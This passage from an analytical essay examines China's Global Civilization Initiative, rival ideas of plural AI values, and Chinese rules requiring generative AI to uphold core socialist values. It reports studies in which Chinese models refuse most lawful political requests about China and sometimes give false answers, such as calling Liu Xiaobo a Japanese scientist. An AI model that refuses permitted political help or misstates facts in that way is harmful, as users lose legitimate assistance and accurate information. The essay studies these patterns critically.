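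Zhang Dongdong's claim is therefore weakest for ethics codes, the rules he emphasizes. It is more convincing for laws backed by a large market, because other countries may have to follow those laws despite having no part in writing them.

### The same worry outside China

Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of the magazine Noema, argues in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment* that people have never agreed on one idea of the good life, so no single set of values can suit every society. He contrasts Silicon Valley's belief in the sovereign individual with Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist ideas of people as dependent on one another, though he admits that this simplifies both sides. The survey results suggest that the contrast simplifies AI models even more, since Chinese models often give the answers he would expect from Silicon Valley.

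Gardels wants developers to recognize many belief systems instead of looking for one universal standard. He doesn't say how a model should do this, or what it should do when users disagree with their own country's prevailing values. He also reports Chinese AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee's view that each culture will censor different things. This view treats a government's ban on criticism of itself as a cultural preference, which many people living under the ban might dispute.

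Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, has a more practical worry. Gardels quotes him as saying that AI models shape how people understand the world, and that French and American values differ "in subtle but important ways". Mensch wants a European company strong enough that Europe doesn't have to depend on American ones. He has a commercial interest in this argument, though that doesn't make it wrong. The differences he describes also make it harder to treat "Western values" as one thing. But local ownership may not produce local values. On Nguyen and Ahmad's map, an early Mistral model had exactly the same self-expression score as GPT-4o, although its position also moved more with the tone of the instructions than any other model's.

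Chatham House argues from colonial history that, for many African countries, the contest between American and Chinese AI matters less than that both are foreign. It says that American systems stress individual autonomy and turn social relationships into commodities, while Chinese systems promote social control. It also criticizes China for collecting Africans' biometric data to train its algorithms. The large gap that Jeripity Venkata found for Nigeria is consistent with the criticism of American systems. None of the studies here tests whether Chinese chatbots promote social control, and the surveys suggest that these chatbots resemble American ones on moral questions.

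Chatham House wants an "overlapping consensus", meaning rules that people from different traditions can each accept for their own reasons. The consensus would draw mainly on the Global South and Europe and include African *ubuntu* values such as harmony and the common good. Chatham House also wants an international human rights framework to protect diversity. The objection to European rules as an imposition is about who writes them, so it is compatible with asking for universal rules. Chatham House wants the formerly colonized to lead the debate.

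None of these three critics relies on the GCI. Gardels argues from disagreement about the good life, Mensch from the risks of dependence, and Chatham House from the experience of colonialism. All three could accept Zhang Dongdong's first two premises and still reject his remedy. Chatham House would have particular reason to reject it, because it counts China among the powers that impose their technology on others, and its human rights framework would give outsiders a standard for judging governments, including China's.

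## Would the initiative's principles produce plural AI values?

Critics of a Western template want AI to reflect more than one tradition, which the GCI seems to promise. Under its principles, though, a government would usually decide what each tradition's values are, because Xi speaks of countries and civilizations almost interchangeably and a civilization has no parliament or regulator of its own to make that decision.

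### Who speaks for a civilization?

R. Evan Ellis, an American specialist on Latin America, objects in The Diplomat's *The Trouble with China's Global Civilization Initiative* that the GCI conflates present-day regimes with traditional cultures. Gao does not say who sorts the "fine" parts of a tradition from the obsolete ones. Ellis says that in a totalitarian system the ruling party does, outlawing some parts of a culture and keeping others for museums and folk festivals.

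Suppose a country bans religious classes for children. A mother there asks an AI assistant how to teach her ten-year-old son to pray, and whether to send him to a class in a neighbor's apartment.

If the assistant follows one worldwide template, a company abroad has decided how to weigh the mother's faith, her son's wishes and the law. A developer with liberal views would probably have it explain the prayers, warn her that the class is illegal and leave the decision to her. That respects her choice but may miss what she wants. *Value systems of artificial intelligence and university students* found that language models ranked theoretical values highest, while the students ranked religious ones highest. The assistant might treat prayer as a subject to understand, when the mother regards it as a duty.

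If each state has its own template, the assistant refuses to help with the class. Whether it helps with prayer at home depends on how broadly the company reads the ban, and a company that fears punishment has reason to read it broadly. In a country with an official religion, an assistant might instead urge the mother to enroll the boy. The world then has several sets of AI values, but the mother gets only one, which she didn't choose.

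GAIGI's rule on obeying local law encourages state templates but does not strictly require them. A company can obey a ban by having its assistant refuse to help people break it, while still letting the assistant explain why believers object. The company has to adopt the state's values only if the law also dictates what the assistant must endorse.

If users choose their own assistants, the mother picks one that shares her faith. It teaches the prayers the way her tradition does, though it should still warn her about the law, since she would face the penalty. If her congregation chooses one assistant for all its members, her son may be worse off, because at fifteen he might ask it whether he can stop praying and get the answer his elders prefer.

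*Culturally-attuned AI* proposes that AI systems learn their values from the community in which they operate, instead of following a universal code. This would let an assistant adapt as the culture changes. But where the state punishes religious practice, believers hide it, and a system that learns from visible behavior could wrongly infer that very few people pray.

The best argument for letting governments decide is that somebody must make binding rules, and a national government usually has a better claim to do so than a foreign company. In GAIGI, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also calls for AI ethics rules that safeguard the "legitimate rights and interests of various groups". A government that took this seriously could leave most religious questions to users and communities. GAIGI therefore permits variety within a country but doesn't require it, and the government that restricts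 a practice would also decide which interests are legitimate.

### Core socialist values in Chinese AI

China has used its own freedom to choose by writing the Party's values into law. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023, and Pan and Xu (2026) explain how they work in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold core socialist values, an official list of twelve that includes democracy, freedom and patriotism. The article also bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 requires services that could sway public opinion or help people mobilize to undergo a security assessment and register before launch. Violators face penalties under existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

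By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered under these rules, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies. After a campaign that year against the misuse of AI, the internet regulator reported that companies such as 360 had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, gives companies and assessors a way to test for compliance. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the organizations that drafted it. The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values and nine are kinds of discrimination, while the rest cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy and unreliable advice. Assessors draw on three banks of test questions:

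| Question bank | Minimum size | What it covers | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 | All 31 risks | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | The 17 risks on core socialist values and discrimination | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 500 | China's political system, beliefs, customs, ethnicity and history, among other subjects | Model refuses at most 5% |

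An assistant therefore can't pass if it refuses every question about religion. In China it should be able to tell the mother how Muslims or Christians pray. Her question about the class is different, because "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations" is one of the eight violations of core socialist values. The standard gives believers some protection by treating discrimination based on belief as a risk. It also expects models to answer questions about China's political system, but "harming the national image" is another of the eight violations, so a model has to answer carefully.

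The remaining violations include subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information. None concerns how to weigh family duty against personal choice. A model with liberal views on divorce could meet the standard. This may help explain why Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models answer moral questions much as Americans do. The standard does far more to protect the Chinese state from criticism than to give AI a distinctively Chinese view of how to live.

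### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They took the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time.

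Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

Pan and Xu considered whether training data or commercial priorities could explain the gap. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, which suggests that training data plays some part, but the difference between Chinese and American models was larger than the difference between languages. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM was the most open of the Chinese models, and the version tested was released before the Measures took effect. These results fit the view that regulation causes many of the refusals, though Pan and Xu caution that they can't prove it. Most of the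 models they tested date from 2023.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organizing a petition. Each set of three requests had one about China, one about a foreign democracy and one about an invented place, identical except for the place names and the word for the government. In English, four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% about a foreign democracy and 28.5% about an invented place. Kimi, a Chinese model, gave detailed advice on a petition in a Canadian city but steered the user toward official channels when the cities were Chinese.

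The Chinese models were especially likely to refuse requests to organize people. They refused more than half of the requests to mobilize others for pro-government causes, compared with 42% of requests that only criticized a government. In Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about a foreign democracy was roughly 42 points smaller, and the models more often deflected questions without openly refusing.

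Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful ones and found that the difference between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for politics. But shuffling the national labels among the eight models produced a result at least that large about a quarter of the time, so this does not establish that Chinese models are stricter about politics in general. The finding about China specifically is much firmer because it compares each model with itself.

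### Does every society censor something?

Kai-Fu Lee responds to complaints about Chinese censorship by arguing that every culture censors something. According to Gardels, Lee said that China might censor criticism of the Party, the West restricts sensitive speech about race and gender, and the Islamic world will censor blasphemy. Each "great cultural space" will set its AI's limits accordingly.

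There is some evidence that American developers can also build political limits into their models, whether or not they mean to. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* examined refusals by three older American models, which have since been replaced: Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro. All three were much more likely to refuse when the prompt asked them to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one.

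The comparison works less well for criticism of those in power. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, American models refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none of the matching requests about a foreign democracy. The matching requests included ones about American cities such as Washington and Atlanta. If each society's models tended to refuse criticism of its own government, American models should have refused requests about American politics most often. But the requests did not cover race or gender, so Lee could still be right about those subjects.

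Lee also doesn't address whether people can challenge a restriction. If a company's chatbot refuses to discuss immigration, its users can criticize the company, switch to a competitor or ask lawmakers to intervene, and they can use another chatbot to help write their complaint. A state that restricts criticism of itself can restrict complaints about that rule too. Lee is right that China is not unique, because some Western restrictions also come from the state, and blasphemy laws can be as hard to challenge as China's rules.

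Cultural spaces also don't stay separate. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that examined Chinese political material in CulturaX, an open dataset for training language models. The evidence suggests that China's information controls may also affect Western models, though it doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated them. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of Chinese censorship in every model it covered and identified Chinese speakers abroad as people this could harm.

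Open-source models could carry the restrictions further. Liu and colleagues point out that if developers train a refusal into a model, every copy inherits it, though they could not determine how often this happens. A Kenyan app built on a Chinese model might decline to help with a petition about Beijing, even though no Kenyan law forbids the petition. A defender of China's rules could say that they are for China's own public and that Beijing asks no one to copy them. That is a fair defense of the rules within China, but it doesn't help Kenyan users whose app has inherited the restrictions.

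### Taiwan, the Uyghurs and weaker states

In her comment for DigiChina, Costigan considers how China's promises would apply to Taiwan, which is developing its own language model to reduce its dependence on Chinese data and models. Developers are using Taiwanese government data, the languages of Taiwan's ethnic minorities and traditional Chinese characters, which mainland China has simplified. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project. Her prediction is plausible, though she cites no Chinese statement against the project. In cultural terms, the project does what the GCI recommends, because it uses new technology to keep an inherited script and small languages in use. Beijing could consistently answer that promises made to countries don't apply because Taiwan is part of China, but that would mean political status matters more than culture.

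Ellis makes a similar charge about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. He says that Beijing has interned more than a million of them to try to eliminate their culture, and that it evidently doesn't think the GCI applies within China. China denies the accusation and describes the camps as vocational training centers. Ellis also argues that the word "civilization" favors states with links to ancient empires, such as China, Iran and Egypt, and that it recalls the mistreatment of Indigenous peoples in Latin America. If each state had its own AI template, peoples without a state would be in the weakest position.

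China responds that non-interference protects weaker countries, in keeping with GAIGI's promise of equal rights for all. A small country can rarely build a leading model or dictate terms to a company that does. If outsiders may override its values for a good enough reason, the most powerful outsiders will probably decide which reasons are good enough.

People outside the Chinese government share parts of this concern. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that AI rules made without the Global South could repeat the cultural imposition of colonialism. Schaefer thinks developing countries are wary of having to follow rules from institutions they didn't build. Even Costigan says that China's offer to protect countries from exclusion probably carries weight in most of the world, where there is no leading AI lab.

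Ellis would reply that sovereignty is only one of several principles, and that without the others, whoever seizes a territory can do what they like to the people in it. He also notes that China imposed heavy economic sanctions on Australia after Canberra called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, so weaker states can't count on Beijing to follow its own principle. Non-interference could still help in AI, for example by supporting a small country that wants a foreign chatbot to handle its languages and customs properly. But it doesn't help the mother in the earlier example, whose problem is with her own government.

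### Can a rule against imposing values settle a hard case?

"Do not impose your values on others" is itself a rule for everyone. A missionary religion or a human rights movement may believe it has a duty to spread its values, and through the GCI, China asks governments that share this belief not to act on it. If all values depended on culture, this rule would too, and nobody would have grounds for asking every civilization to follow it.

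A defender can answer that the GCI doesn't treat all values as relative. The rule governs how people who disagree treat one another, and they can accept it without agreeing on much else. Wang defends the common values in much the same way. This answer removes the contradiction, but the defender still has to explain why, if one rule can bind every civilization, another can't, such as a ban on punishing people for their religion.

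The reasons for the rule also seem to apply within countries. If it is wrong for a strong state to dictate values to a weak one, it may also be wrong for a government to dictate them to a religious minority. A government does have authority over its own citizens that no foreign power has, but liberals and the Chinese Communist Party disagree about where this authority comes from and what limits it.

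The common values don't resolve such disputes either. The mother and an official in her country could both endorse freedom, but she means the freedom to raise her son in her faith, while he means a child's freedom from religious pressure. Telling an assistant to uphold freedom would not settle which of them it should side with.

Human rights can be vague too, but some are more specific than the initiative's principles. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights commits its parties to respect parents' liberty to educate their children in their own religion, and a UN committee reviews how governments apply the covenant. This commitment is defined, though governments can still argue about its limits.

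The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong (2020), in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, explains how people can use culture to avoid such commitments. Those who want to ignore an ethical demand on AI can claim that their culture lacks the value behind it, such as privacy, or holds a conflicting value, such as approval of state intervention. In the example, the official might say that his country has no tradition of private religious teaching, or that its people put social harmony first. Either claim could be sincere and partly true, but it would be more credible if the people under the ban could safely dispute it.

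Wong also argues that supporters of a human rights approach to AI have neglected cultural diversity, although human rights theorists have long recognized its importance. The approach may therefore not apply straightforwardly outside the West, and it is philosophically incomplete until it explains what role, if any, culture should play. He concludes that it has to take cultural values into account, for practical as well as philosophical reasons. He returned to the subject in a later chapter, *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights*.

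Zhang Dongdong cites Wong's 2020 paper to support a narrower point, that countries stress the superiority of their own values and think governance based on their own culture is best. This is part of his evidence for a "civilization deficit". He doesn't mention the warning about excuses, which applies directly to his proposal. Wong's criticism of the human rights approach would have helped Zhang more, because it supports his complaint that supposedly universal rules overlook culture. But Wong wants to improve the human rights approach, and Zhang offers no comparable safeguard against a government that uses culture as an excuse.
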